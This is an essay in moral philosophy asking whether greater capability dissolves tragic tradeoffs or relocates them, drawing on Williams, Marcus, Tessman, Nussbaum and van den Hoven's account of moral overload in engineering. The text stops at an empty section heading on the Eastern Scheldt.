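# Greater capability and tragic moral tradeoffs: are they dissolved or relocated?

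## What a tragic tradeoff is and what it would mean to end one

A tragic tradeoff is a choice in which every option requires the agent to give up something of grave moral weight. Philosophers have mostly asked what a person should do when facing one, and whether she can avoid doing wrong. Another question is what happens to these choices as agents become more capable. One view is that they disappear, because more power and knowledge bring options in which nobody has to lose anything serious. The opposing view is that they reappear elsewhere, because new options bring new duties, new people with claims, and new conflicts between them.

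A lifeguard is alone on a beach when two swimmers get into trouble, one far to her left and one far to her right. She is strong enough to bring in either of them, but the other will drown in the meantime. Both are strangers, and she has no reason to prefer one life to the other.

The courses of action open to her make up her option set: swim left, swim right, or stay on the sand. Staying is plainly the worst. Each of the others leaves one person dead, so she faces a tragic tradeoff. Whether she also faces a moral dilemma depends on what she owes the swimmers. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Dilemma of Moral Overload* gives the basic definition in three lines:

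1. An agent ought to do one thing, A.
2. She also ought to do another, B.
3. She cannot do both.

Let A be saving the left-hand swimmer and B saving the right-hand one. The third line is true by the setup, but the first two are less obvious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, few people would say that the rescuer does wrong whichever swimmer she saves. The natural reading is that she has a single duty, to save one or the other. Sayre-McCord's *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) likewise sets aside choices among equally needy people when none has a particular claim on the agent's help.

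That is why it matters that the rescuer is a lifeguard. Her job gives her a duty to swimmers in distress that most people on the beach lack, and each of the two swimmers can claim a rescue from her. A doctor may be in the same position. Greenspan (1983) reports the philosopher Ruth Marcus's view that a doctor with two patients equally in need ought to save each, even though he cannot save both. Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, explains that philosophers dispute whether two such duties ever bind at once, but the tradeoff remains either way because one swimmer drowns.

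Other kinds of difficulty can look much like the lifeguard's. Suppose only one swimmer is in danger, the other is waving to friends, and the lifeguard cannot tell which is which. There is a right choice, but she does not know what it is. Sayre-McCord calls this an epistemic dilemma, and a pair of binoculars would end it. In the original case, she already knows all she needs to know but still cannot save both swimmers.

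A choice can also be hard without being tragic. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes someone who must pick between one friend's birthday party and another friend's retirement party. That is an ordinary choice, even if she finds it hard. If she has promised both friends she will come, all three lines of the definition arguably hold and she has a moral dilemma, though a small one. A tragic dilemma is a moral dilemma in which every option involves a grave wrong or loss. In the best-known example, from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and says both will die if she refuses.

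How serious a failure must be to make a tradeoff tragic is open to argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one way to decide, from the philosopher Lisa Tessman. She separates failures that another good can make up for from those that impose a loss no one should have to bear. Missing a party is a failure of the first kind, and failing to save a drowning swimmer is one of the second.

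### What greater capability could change

Only the last of the definition's three lines is about what the agent can do, so greater capability affects that line first. Capability here means what an agent can bring about, know, foresee and coordinate. Each of these would change the situation on the beach differently.

More power is the simplest way to end a tragic tradeoff. With a fast motorboat, the lifeguard can pick up both swimmers, an option she didn't have before.

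Knowledge can help her use the options she already has. If she knew that the right-hand swimmer had hold of a buoy and could last another ten minutes, she would go left first and then right. She could have saved both all along, so the third line of the dilemma was never true. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* calls such situations false dilemmas, which seem to offer no way out although an inventive person can find one. But knowledge may not help, since she might learn only that both swimmers have a minute left.

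Foresight can prevent a dilemma from arising. A lifeguard who had seen the rip current coming could have closed the water or asked for a colleague. The same pandemic paper observes that moral conflicts often follow from bad decisions in the recent past. It points to governments whose cuts to healthcare budgets made dilemmas more likely once the virus arrived, when it was too late to choose the better option.

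Coordination matters when there are several agents. Suppose there is a second lifeguard on the beach, and both lifeguards go after the left-hand swimmer. They save only one person, although they could have saved both if one lifeguard had called out to the other.

### Resolving, dissolving and relocating a conflict

Resolving a conflict means identifying the best option, even though a serious claim stays unmet. If a lifeguard can save only one of two swimmers, and the one on the left is more likely to survive the tow to shore, she may have good reason to go left. That settles what she should do, but the claim of the swimmer on the right is still unmet. The moral remainder is whatever the lifeguard still owes or fittingly feels afterwards, such as regret, guilt, an apology to the family or an attempt at repair.

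Dissolving a conflict means changing the situation so that all the serious claims can be met together, as the motorboat does. In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available alternative is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Resolving a conflict answers only the obvious question, whereas dissolving it makes the answer to the tragic question yes. Nussbaum thinks people should face the tragic question partly because doing so helps them design a society in which tragic choices come up less often.

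A little notation makes the idea of dissolving exact. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012), in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, take it from the economist Timur Kuran. Let X be the agent's option set. Each of her values sets a threshold that an acceptable option has to meet. The options in X that meet every threshold form a smaller set, Xₘ, the moral opportunity set. When Xₘ is empty, the agent cannot live by her values, and Kuran calls her morally overloaded. On the beach the thresholds are that the left-hand swimmer lives and that the right-hand swimmer lives:

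- Without the boat, X = {left, right, stay} and Xₘ is empty.
- With the boat, X = {left, right, stay, boat} and Xₘ = {boat}.

An easier way to fill the empty set is to lower a threshold. The town could announce that a lifeguard owes each swimmer only her best effort. Xₘ would then have members, but a swimmer would still drown. Van den Hoven and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that changing a moral code to avoid dilemmas always makes it weaker. Dissolving a conflict therefore has to mean enlarging or altering X without changing the standards.

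Relocating a conflict means ending it in one place while causing a comparable one at another time, for another person, between other values or at another level of decision. For example, the motorboat may have come from the next bay, where a swimmer now drowns without it. The town may buy cameras that spot trouble early but also film everyone who undresses on the beach, so safety now conflicts with privacy. Or the council may take on the lifeguard's problem, because it has to divide three boats among five beaches.

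A solution relocates a tragic conflict only if it causes a new conflict that is comparably serious. Suppose the boat brings both swimmers ashore unconscious, and the hut on the beach holds one set of oxygen equipment. If the lifeguard had saved only one of them, nobody would have had to choose who gets the oxygen, so the boat caused this conflict. If the swimmer who goes without oxygen will die, the boat has relocated the tragedy. If he will only feel ill for the afternoon, the new conflict is not comparably serious, and it is fair to say that the boat dissolved the original one. If a house in the town burns down that evening and the fire crew can reach only one of two bedrooms, that conflict is not a relocation either, because the boat did not cause it.

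A new conflict can be comparably serious even if it is milder than the old one, as losing a leg is milder than losing a life but still grave. The test also doesn't depend on how often the new conflict occurs. For both reasons, relocation can be a real gain. Suppose the beach has ten of these emergencies in a decade and, without the boat, one person dies in each. With the boat, the oxygen runs short in two of the ten, and one person dies each time. The conflict has relocated in two cases and dissolved in eight, and deaths have fallen from ten to two.

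Real cases are harder to judge. Van den Hoven and colleagues discuss nuclear energy, which can reduce greenhouse gas emissions and supply power reliably but leaves radioactive waste that people must store for thousands of years. The first condition clearly holds, since the reactors produce the waste. Whether the second holds depends on how one weighs a long-lasting risk to future generations against the harm from emissions, and people who agree on the physics can disagree about that.

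### Contingent and necessary conflicts

The lifeguard's conflict is contingent, because both swimmers could survive and she has to choose between them only because her means, knowledge and time are limited. A conflict is necessary when no possible state of affairs could satisfy both demands. If she had promised each swimmer's family that she would reach their relative before the other one, a boat would let her save both people, but no boat could let her keep both promises. Even unlimited power would leave necessary conflicts in place, so the question is whether any grave conflict is necessary, or only cases like this pair of foolish promises.

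*Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* states that engineering innovation can help resolve a conflict when the values clash only in light of certain technical possibilities, not in themselves. Van den Hoven and colleagues similarly concede that innovation can make the impossible feasible but never logically possible.

A consistent moral code can still lead to a necessary conflict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Marcus counts a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The rule that people should keep their promises is consistent in this sense, because there could be a world in which nobody makes promises that clash. Yet once the lifeguard has made her two promises, no one can keep both. Marcus's definition therefore doesn't show that every conflict under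 a sensible moral code is contingent, although it can seem to.

An agent may also be unable to reach the better world. The encyclopedia's example is a defence attorney who must keep her client's confidences and also be candid with the court. These duties are compatible in a world where clients never commit perjury. But that doesn't help an attorney whose client has just lied under oath, and it is not obvious that any increase in her own abilities would let her bring about such a world.

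### The dissolution thesis and the relocation thesis

In its strongest form, the dissolution thesis is that growing capability eventually leaves an agent with no tragic tradeoffs to face. Such tradeoffs depend on the "cannot" in the third line, which mostly reflects facts about the world that agents can change. As the option set grows, it becomes more likely to include an option that meets every serious claim. Supporters of the thesis can accept that new conflicts appear along the way. Van den Hoven and colleagues, who claim only that some dilemmas have engineering solutions, acknowledge that prenatal testing confronts parents with a choice they did not have before. They also acknowledge the problem of nuclear waste, but add that engineers are exploring new reactor types and fuel cycles in response. Supporters of the thesis generalise that reply, arguing that new conflicts will tend to be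 rarer or milder than the old ones, or will be solvable in the same way.

At its strongest, the relocation thesis holds that capability changes the first two lines of the dilemma as well as the third, which is a much stronger claim than that inventions have side effects. Someone who cannot help another person has an excuse, but once she can help, she loses that excuse and the other person has a claim on her. On Danaher and Sætra's account, new technological options bring new tradeoffs between values, and people sometimes create new duties when they settle those tradeoffs. Their example is the telephone. When phones were fixed to the wall, a person who went out could not be reached, but someone with a mobile phone may have to explain why she did not answer.

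Danaher and Sætra say that a new option sometimes just makes life easier, as when a car allows the guest with two invitations to look in at both parties. They are also describing what people believe they owe, and they leave open whether the moral truth ever changes. The relocation thesis is stronger. It is true only if real obligations grow with ability and enough of the resulting conflicts are as grave as the ones they replace, however capable the agent becomes.

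The disagreement is over whether a person's obligations grow as fast as her resources. *What Do We Have to Lose?*, drawing on Kuran, describes moral overload as what happens when a person's obligations exceed her material resources. In its example, a man named Jaap believes he ought to attend a protest in the United States but cannot afford the flight. If Jaap's obligations stay the same, more money closes the gap. If they grow as fast as his bank balance, the gap remains, because once he can pay for this flight, he also has to justify missing the other protests he could now afford to reach.

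## What remains after the best available choice

If the lifeguard can reach only one of the two swimmers, she may choose well and still leave the other to drown. Philosophers disagree about whether she has failed him or has only been unlucky. If he had a real claim to be rescued, a more capable lifeguard would need a way to avoid having to choose, because choosing better would still leave one swimmer's claim unmet.

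For a long time, most moral philosophers assumed that a person always has at least one option that a sound moral theory would not condemn. Johnson (2005), in *Purity and Tragedy*, credits the philosopher Bernard Williams with starting the modern debate by asking why they assumed this. Williams raised the question in his 1965 paper "Ethical Consistency", and philosophers have been responding to it ever since.

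### Why Williams compares obligations with desires

In the paper, collected in *Problems of the Self*, Williams begins with beliefs. Suppose a man believes that a certain person became a government minister in October 1964 and that this person is a Conservative. He then learns that no minister who took office that month was a Conservative. The discovery itself weakens at least one of his beliefs, because to believe something is to believe that it is true, and these two cannot both be true. Once he decides which one is false, he no longer holds it. He may be sorry to lose it, but only if he wanted it to be true.

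Desires are different. Another man is thirsty but comfortable in his chair, and the drinks are elsewhere. Realising that he cannot both stay seated and have a drink makes him no less thirsty or lazy. If he stays in the chair, that does not make his desire for a drink a mistake. It may come back later, or turn into regret if he has missed his chance.

Williams argues that conflicting obligations are like the thirsty man's desires in both respects. Seeing that two obligations clash does not weaken either of them. The agent is trying to act for the best while accepting that both apply to her, rather than trying to find out which one is an error and discard it. After she has acted, the obligation she did not meet can persist as regret, even if she is sure she chose rightly, and she may try to make it up to the people whose claim she neglected.

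Williams's main example comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. The goddess Artemis has sent bad weather that traps the Greek fleet at Aulis on its way to Troy. A prophet announces that the fleet can sail only if its commander, Agamemnon, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia, and Agamemnon kills her. Williams imagines that sensible men reminded Agamemnon of his responsibilities as a commander and of how many people were involved, and that he accepted what they said. Williams thinks it would still be glib to call him irrational for lying awake afterwards. Agamemnon lies awake because he is certain that he has killed his daughter, not because he doubts that he chose correctly.

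A critic could reply that this is only natural distress at having done something horrible, and is not evidence of what Agamemnon owed. Williams answers with a less dramatic case. Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason may regret breaking it. That regret is hard to explain as a natural reaction to pain, since she regrets the broken promise itself. Her regret seems to depend on the thought that she ought to have kept it.

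If Williams is right, some well-known theories describe moral conflict badly. The British philosopher R. M. Hare held that a conflict shows that the agent's principles are too simple and that she should revise them. Williams points out that Agamemnon could then regret only that he came to Aulis with the wrong principles. Having revised them, he could also face a second sacrifice without qualms. Williams thinks he might learn instead to stay out of such situations, and that this lesson makes sense only if both obligations really apply in them. (Ruth Marcus later argued that people have a duty to prevent such conflicts.)

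W. D. Ross, another British philosopher, came closer to Williams's view. He distinguished prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, from the actual duty an agent has after weighing them. Ross thought that an outweighed duty can still leave the agent with something to make up for. Williams finds it unclear how Ross's theory could allow this, and Johnson makes a similar point. If prima facie duties create no obligation by themselves, comparing them is like weighing ten weightless black beans against ten weightless white ones.

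Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, concedes that some readers will doubt that Agamemnon had two real obligations, or will think that one was obviously more pressing. A modern reader may well feel that nobody could be obliged to kill a child for a war. Matchett suggests that Sophie, the mother in the Nazi camp, is a more convincing example, because human beings created her situation and it is hard to see how she could rank her children. Williams's argument needs only one case in which both obligations are real, so it does not depend on Agamemnon's.

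### The argument that dilemmas are contradictory

Many philosophers think that no such case can exist, because describing one leads to a contradiction. Let *a* be furthering the expedition and *b* be refraining from killing Iphigenia. The argument, which Williams sets out himself, runs as follows:

1. Agamemnon ought to do *a*.
2. Agamemnon ought to do *b*.
3. He cannot do both *a* and *b*.
4. If someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, he ought to do both. Williams calls this the agglomeration principle.
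5. So Agamemnon ought to do both *a* and *b* (from 1, 2 and 4).
6. "Ought" implies "can": if someone ought to do something, he is able to do it.
7. So it is not the case that Agamemnon ought to do both *a* and *b* (from 3 and 6).

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. The story guarantees line 3, so the mistake must be in line 1, 2, 4 or 6.

Opponents of dilemmas keep the two general principles and reject line 1 or line 2. Usually they argue that one obligation outweighs the other, so only the weightier one binds. That reply does not work for Sophie, because both of her obligations come from the same duty to protect her children, so neither outweighs the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opponents such as Michael Zimmerman say that Sophie has a single duty to save one child or the other, like a passer-by who can save only one of two drowning strangers. Some philosophers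 find this reading less plausible when every option is forbidden, as Sophie's options seem to be, than when an agent only has two duties to help.

Supporters of dilemmas accept lines 1 and 2 and have to give up a principle. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought" implies "can", treating dilemmas as counterexamples. Williams kept that principle and rejected agglomeration. According to Williams, Agamemnon thinks that he ought to do *each* of the two things, not that he ought to do both, and each is something he can do. Other judgments fail to combine in the same way. For example, Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both.

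Dropping agglomeration altogether also blocks some valid inferences. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) borrows an example about Smith, who ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist, so he ought not to fight. It clearly follows that he ought to perform alternative service, but standard logics of obligation reach that conclusion only by first combining his two obligations. Beirlaen therefore proposes a weaker rule, on which two obligations combine only if the agent can meet both. This rule permits the conclusion about Smith and blocks line 5 for Agamemnon.

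A second argument against dilemmas uses neither of the disputed principles. In the circumstances, sparing Iphigenia means not furthering the expedition. If whatever an obligatory act brings with it is also obligatory, then Agamemnon ought not to further the expedition. But by line 1, he ought to further it. The same act would be both obligatory and forbidden, which seems impossible. The encyclopedia presents this as the stronger argument because its principles look more like truths about the meaning of "ought".

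Philosophers who accept moral dilemmas commonly reply that an obligation to do something does not extend to everything that comes with doing it. For example, nobody can help a robbery victim unless there has been a robbery, but that doesn't make the robbery obligatory. Williams also doubts that obligation spreads in this way, and he objects that describing the conflict in these terms hides its real source, which is that Agamemnon cannot do both of the things he ought to do.

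This logic does not show that a dilemma would last once the agent could do both things. A change in the wind would make line 3 false, and both arguments need that line. On Beirlaen's rule, Agamemnon's two obligations would then combine, and he ought both to sail and to leave his daughter alive.

### Can regret be fitting when nobody did wrong?

Supporters of dilemmas need a positive reason to accept lines 1 and 2 together, and one of the main reasons they give is moral remainder. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she gives up, and most people would think something was wrong with her if she did not. Supporters add that guilt is fitting only when a person has done wrong, and conclude that Sophie does wrong whichever child she gives up.

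Terrance McConnell and other opponents object that this assumes what it is meant to prove. Everyone agrees that some painful feeling is fitting, but it might be regret, which does not require the belief that one has done wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain, though she has done nothing wrong. Anyone who insists that Sophie should feel guilt rather than regret is already assuming that she faces a dilemma.

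Even guilt may have other sources. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, notes that remorse is also fitting when someone later decides she chose wrongly, or when she caused the conflict by knowingly making incompatible promises. A driver who is not at fault may also feel guilty after killing a child who sledged under his car. People understand his reaction, and might be disturbed if he felt nothing, but they don't conclude that he did wrong.

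Apologies and compensation are no better as proof. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person she let down. Simon Blackburn gives the example of a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda and then takes time to encourage Belinda, even though the coach never had a conflict of duties.

Thomas Hill, working from Kant's ethics, allows that a moral theory may have gaps, or cases where it cannot determine what the agent should do. A gap would leave Sophie without guidance, but it would not condemn her for either choice. She could still feel deep distress, because a person who values others does not stop valuing the one she could not save. Hill also thinks that people always ought morally "to act rightly from that point on", however badly they behaved before then. *How Should One Feel?*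 (2002) goes further than any of these replies by arguing that a truly admirable agent would not feel guilt, remorse or regret about acting in a dilemma.

These objections succeed against the simplest form of the argument, because a feeling alone cannot show that a claim went unmet. Fives (2024) makes a similar point about Williams in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, arguing that even if obligations conflict, a further step is needed to explain why someone should regret not acting on a reason that was overridden.

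The missing step may have more to do with the victim than with the agent. The medic's patient suffers for his own benefit, since the operation saves his life. The driver did not choose to hit anyone. Agamemnon chose to kill Iphigenia for other people's purposes, and she got nothing in return. She could reasonably complain that he wronged her, even if he could show that every alternative was worse. The drowned swimmer's complaint is weaker, because the lifeguard did not use him for anything and could not have saved him without abandoning someone else. So the case for a real unmet claim is stronger for Iphigenia than for the swimmer, and a person could consistently accept her claim and reject his.

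Someone who denies that genuine moral dilemmas exist can still reply that the complaint has no force if the sacrifice was justified. Johnson thinks the debate has stalled because the two sides start from different pictures of moral life and disagree about whether a blameless course of action is always available.

### Dilemmas as a distance from an ideal

A third position is that the principles in the contradiction describe a regulative ideal, a goal that guides what people do even though they may never reach it. The encyclopedia describes John Holbo's version of this view, in which the principles hold fully only in ideal worlds. In the actual world, they require an agent who faces a conflict to keep looking for a permissible option, although there may not be one. A dilemma then shows how far the world falls short of the ideal and doesn't make morality contradictory.

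This view fits the dissolution thesis, since a more capable agent can search more widely and create new options. But the ideal may require more than capability. Matchett suggests that neither Agamemnon nor Sophie would face a tragic choice in Kant's "Kingdom of Ends", an imagined community whose members all act on shared moral laws and never coerce one another. Sophie's dilemma would disappear there because the guard would behave decently, without her gaining any power.

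Williams would question whether ethics has such an ideal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* explain, he held that a rational person must regard conflicts between beliefs as ultimately removable, because there is one set of facts for the beliefs to match. He thought that a rational person need not regard ethical conflicts this way.

### Tragic action and unavoidable failure

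In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse judges a decision separately from the action that follows. She holds that an action is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances, except in tragic dilemmas, where a virtuous person may make the right decision and still do something too terrible to call right. Because the virtuous person acts with great pain, the action does not show bad character, but it still mars their life.

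Lisa Tessman argues that morality's demands can make failure unavoidable. She calls a requirement non-negotiable if breaking it imposes the kind of loss no one should have to bear. If two such requirements conflict, the agent fails whatever she does, although Tessman thinks the agent can still have guidance about which option to take. Alan Donagan would deny that such requirements conflict. He held that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions, so apparent exceptions are part of the rule. On this view, Agamemnon either broke the rule against killing or acted within its terms, and he faced no dilemma in either case.

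Hursthouse and Tessman both explain how the best decision can leave something seriously wrong, but their explanations have different implications for how to fix it. If the problem is that a good person has to do something terrible, having someone else or a machine do it would help. That would not help if the problem is that a victim bears a loss no one should have to bear.

### What this means for a more capable agent

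Suppose Agamemnon had an adviser who could prove that the sacrifice was the best option. The proof would resolve the conflict, but it would not answer Nussbaum's tragic question, which is whether any of his options avoids serious wrongdoing. Now suppose he also had a drug that would let Iphigenia die without pain or fear. The drug would reduce the harm, but if she has a claim not to be killed by her father, the sacrifice would still violate it. He could meet that claim only if something like a change in the wind made the sacrifice unnecessary.

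If the best available choice leaves no real claims unmet, there were never any dilemmas for greater capability to dissolve. Greater capability could still reduce losses, some of them terrible. A careful person who denies that dilemmas exist will count Iphigenia's death as a loss in its own right, separate from her pain, and will also want the wind to change so that she doesn't have to be sacrificed. So people who believe in dilemmas and people who don't often recommend the same thing.

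They are more likely to disagree about partial success. Suppose a boat cuts deaths at the beach from ten in a decade to two. Someone who sees only costs can say that most of the job is done and weigh the last two deaths against the price of a second boat. For Tessman, if those deaths are losses that no one should have to bear, the eight rescues do not make up for them. On her view, the town might still be unable to afford the second boat, but it could not treat the matter as closed.

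Williams's argument about remainder is compatible with the dissolution thesis. He limits his discussion to contingent conflicts, such as the thirsty man's, which would end if the man found a drink within reach. He sets aside necessary conflicts, such as when a man thinks he ought both to avoid all blood sports and to go foxhunting. Williams doubts that such cases raise interesting questions of their own, but he does not show that every grave conflict is contingent.

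Bernard Williams concludes in "Ethical Consistency" that moral conflicts are "neither systematically avoidable, nor all soluble without remainder". His reasons for thinking them unavoidable are mainly about attitudes. A person who wants less frustration can try to have fewer desires, but she cannot decide to ignore moral claims while still believing that they are real. Nor can she assume that every conflict was her own fault and that she could have avoided it. Those are good reasons to reject indifference as a solution, but they don't show how many conflicts an agent could prevent if she had far more control over the world than people have now.

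### Does a later solution cancel what was owed?

Suppose the town buys its motorboat the summer after one of the swimmers drowned. The lifeguard could not have used the boat on the day he drowned, so the purchase is no evidence that she did wrong. The boat meets the claims of later swimmers, but it does nothing to meet whatever claim the dead man had.

It matters whether someone can still deliver what was owed. If a hospital has one dose of a drug for two patients and a second dose arrives a week later, the late dose may still meet much of the second patient's claim, although she has gone a week without treatment. Williams allows that an unmet obligation may take a new object, as when someone makes it up to the people she let down, but that once the occasion is "irreparably past" there may be room for nothing but regret. The lifeguard cannot make it up to the man who drowned, though she can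 still explain to his family what happened.

Opponents of dilemmas can agree with most of this. If the lifeguard did no wrong, the boat has no wrong to cancel. But Ross's promise-breaker shows that people can owe something to those they disappoint even when they acted rightly. Williams's later work also allows for repair without fault. Fives cites Williams's example of a modern court, which may hold someone responsible for injuries from fireworks that went off by accident in a railway station.

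New knowledge can even increase what people owe. If the town learns that a working boat was in the lifeguard's shed all along and that she forgot to check, then the dilemma was only apparent, since she could have saved both swimmers. McConnell observes that people do not just "let bygones be bygones" in moral matters, and that someone who did the wrong thing in a merely apparent dilemma may owe reparation. Finding the boat would help the town protect future swimmers, but it would also strengthen the claim of the dead man's family against the town.

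## How a new option can satisfy both obligations

Buying a boat after a drowning can still spare the next lifeguard from having to choose. In "Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload" (reprinted in PDH Academy's *Florida Engineers Laws and Rules Course 2013 to 2015*, 2014), van den Hoven and colleagues argue that engineers could end some other moral conflicts in the same way. They observe that people usually look for moral solutions to moral problems, by weighing the values at stake and deciding which should come first. But a dilemma exists only because something in the world stops the agent from doing everything she ought to do, and engineers can sometimes change it.

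### Moral overload and moral struggle

Kuran introduces moral overload in *Moral overload and its alleviation* (1998) with a traveller in a hurry whose dinner bill at a roadside restaurant is $13.64. He thinks the waitress deserves a 15 percent tip, which would bring the total to about $15.69, but he has only $5, $10 and $50 notes. He can leave $15, which is less than he thinks fair, or wait for change from the fifty and lose some sleep. He leaves $15 and feels a bit guilty as he drives away. The stakes are small, but like the lifeguard, he has no option that meets both of his standards. A card reader at the table would have let him leave the full tip without waiting for change.

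The philosopher Isaac Levi describes almost the same situation under the name "moral struggle". Van den Hoven and colleagues set out his definition in four steps:

1. The agent has one or more value commitments.
2. Each commitment places a constraint on her options in decisions of a certain type.
3. The decision she faces is of all these types at once, so all the constraints apply.
4. She cannot satisfy all the constraints together.

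Levi's commitments include life goals, tastes and professional commitments as well as moral principles. His definition also allows any number of values and options, while the three-line definition of a dilemma has only two. That makes Levi's definition useful for engineers, who rarely have just two requirements to meet. According to TU Delft OpenCourseWare, they often feel obliged to make the world safer and more sustainable while also creating jobs, protecting privacy and preventing terrorism.

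Kuran lists several ways of coping with moral overload. People may relax a standard once and make up for it later, as the traveller could by tipping double at his next stop. They may also talk themselves out of the conflict. For example, someone who feels he should take the train but prefers the comfort of his car may decide the train is more comfortable because he can read on it. Others avoid situations where the choice comes up, or permanently revise their values.

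Van den Hoven and colleagues point out that this list is missing a strategy they call innovation, which is to change what the agent can do. Innovation can be institutional or technical, but they focus on the technical kind. If an option satisfies every value, the agent has nothing to make up for, whereas even the best trade-off can leave a serious claim unmet.

### Two values, two thresholds and a moving limit

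One of their examples is about a parent who feels obliged to go to the new neighbours' house-warming party (A) and to look after the baby (B), when no babysitter is free. In their notation, M<sub>T</sub>(A & B) means that doing both is possible with technology T. With the technology of ancient Greece, M<sub>G</sub>(A & B) is false. A baby monitor lets the parent listen for the baby from next door, which makes doing both possible without changing either obligation.

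They also hypothesize that the regret people feel after such conflicts often drives technological progress, since people ought to arrange things so that they can meet all their obligations. One of their examples is Germany's environmental technology, which they attribute to political pressure to reconcile economic growth with protecting nature. The examples show that inventors sometimes respond to moral conflicts, but not how often they succeed.

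In many engineering problems the values are matters of degree. Suppose a coastal defence gets a score from 0 to 10 for safety, *s*, and another for ecology, *e*. An acceptable design needs at least 7 on each. With present technology, engineers can build any design for which

*s* + *e* ≤ 12.

A design can score 7 on safety and 5 on ecology, or the reverse, but 7 on both would need a total of 14, and the limit is 12. No feasible design meets the standard of 7 on both, so the moral opportunity set is empty. If a new technique raises the limit to 15, a design that scores 7 on both becomes feasible, and nobody has to lower a standard.

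If the thresholds are *t*<sub>s</sub> and *t*<sub>e</sub> and the technical limit is *k*, then an acceptable design exists exactly when

*t*<sub>s</sub> + *t*<sub>e</sub> ≤ *k*.

A smaller advance, from 12 to 13, would still fall short, but by 1 point instead of 2. Van den Hoven and colleagues count this as an improvement too, because it reduces the overload. Whether the remaining shortfall is tragic depends on what the missing point represents.

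The formula adds the scores together only to describe what engineers can build. It does not imply that a point of safety is worth a point of ecology, so nobody has to weigh human lives against wading birds to use it. The thresholds still have to be set, and *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* recommends basing them on moral obligations, codes and standards. It adds that if a threshold expresses a moral obligation, trading may be acceptable above it but not below it. With a limit of 15, the engineers have one point above the thresholds to divide between safety and ecology as they like.

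### Which conflicts can technology end?

This argument works only for contingent conflicts where the limit is technical. If no possible technology could raise *k* to 14, research would not help. *Safe by Design* gives some reason for optimism, noting that values seldom contradict each other in meaning and that most conflicts in engineering come from what it takes to put them into practice.

However, whether a conflict is contingent or necessary can depend on what people mean by a value. Van den Hoven and colleagues think "smart" security cameras can reconcile security with privacy by restricting who receives the footage. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) distinguishes several ideas of privacy. One requires that information flow only where it is appropriate, as when a patient's records go to her doctor and not to her employer. Smart cameras could meet that requirement. Another is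 secrecy, which means that other people do not have the information at all. If a system has to record people to protect them, no improvement in the cameras will give them secrecy.

Designers may therefore be tempted to choose whichever meaning their design satisfies. In her inaugural lecture, *Values in water*, Doorn (2018) argues that even a technical solution requires people to decide which values matter and when a design protects them well enough. This is true even of the baby monitor, which lets the parent meet both obligations if the baby needs someone who will hear a cry and arrive within a minute. But if the baby needs an adult in the house, the parent is still neglecting the baby.

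Sometimes the limit is social rather than technical. Van den Hoven and colleagues concede that world hunger is arguably a problem of how people distribute food, income and land, so producing more food may not solve it. As a student, Doorn hoped to design a great flood barrier for the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh, but found that stopping commercial forestry upstream might do far more to prevent floods. Stopping the forestry would have required agreement with people further up the river, which a bigger barrier would not have provided.

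The argument also does not show that any particular invention works. Van den Hoven and colleagues mention precision weapons, which are supposed to let an army destroy a military target without killing civilians. They say the example only illustrates the reasoning, and that whether the weapons do what their supporters hope is a separate question. An invention can also improve one thing and worsen another. Modern farming in many Western countries produces more grain per hectare than before but less per unit of energy. Van den Hoven and colleagues therefore claim moral progress only where an innovation brings improvement on every relevant value.

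### What happens when the thresholds rise too

The thresholds may also rise as the technology improves. Suppose engineers raise the limit from 12 to 15, but an acceptable design now needs 8 on each value instead of 7. The thresholds then add up to 16, which exceeds the limit, so the moral opportunity set is empty again. Innovation prevents the conflict only while the limit is at least as high as the sum of the thresholds.

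Thresholds can rise because people's values change. Van de Poel notes that society put more emphasis on sustainability in the second half of the twentieth century, which affected how people judged existing technologies. New technical possibilities can also change what a value requires. Van den Hoven and colleagues reply that technology rarely changes fundamental values, so people can usually judge an innovation by the standards they already have.

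That reply doesn't cover cases in which an invention increases the need it was supposed to meet. *Understanding Flood Governance in the Dutch-Flemish Scheldt Estuary* (Vitale, Crabbé and colleagues, 2025) describes how towns grew in flood-prone areas as flood defences became more reliable, so that a failure would do more harm. Suppose 10,000 people live behind a dike that fails once in 1,000 years on average. On average, 10 people are flooded per year. If the population doubles, the dike can fail only once in 2,000 years to keep that figure at 10, so it has to be better than before even though nobody has become more demanding.

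Doorn gives another Dutch example. Farmers drained peatland to use it, which made the soil sink, so they had to drain it further. This has continued for so long that stopping is now very hard, even though the drainage harms plants and wildlife.

People may also cancel the gain through their own behavior. Van de Poel points out that an energy-saving product is often cheaper to run, so its owners may use it more. In that case the thresholds haven't moved, but the design no longer meets them in practice.

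A higher threshold relocates a tragic conflict only if falling short of it is about as serious as the original failure. A flooded cellar is not as serious as a drowning. But new residents of the growing town could drown just as the old ones could, so the dike's builders may have moved part of the danger to them.

### The plan to close the Eastern Scheldt

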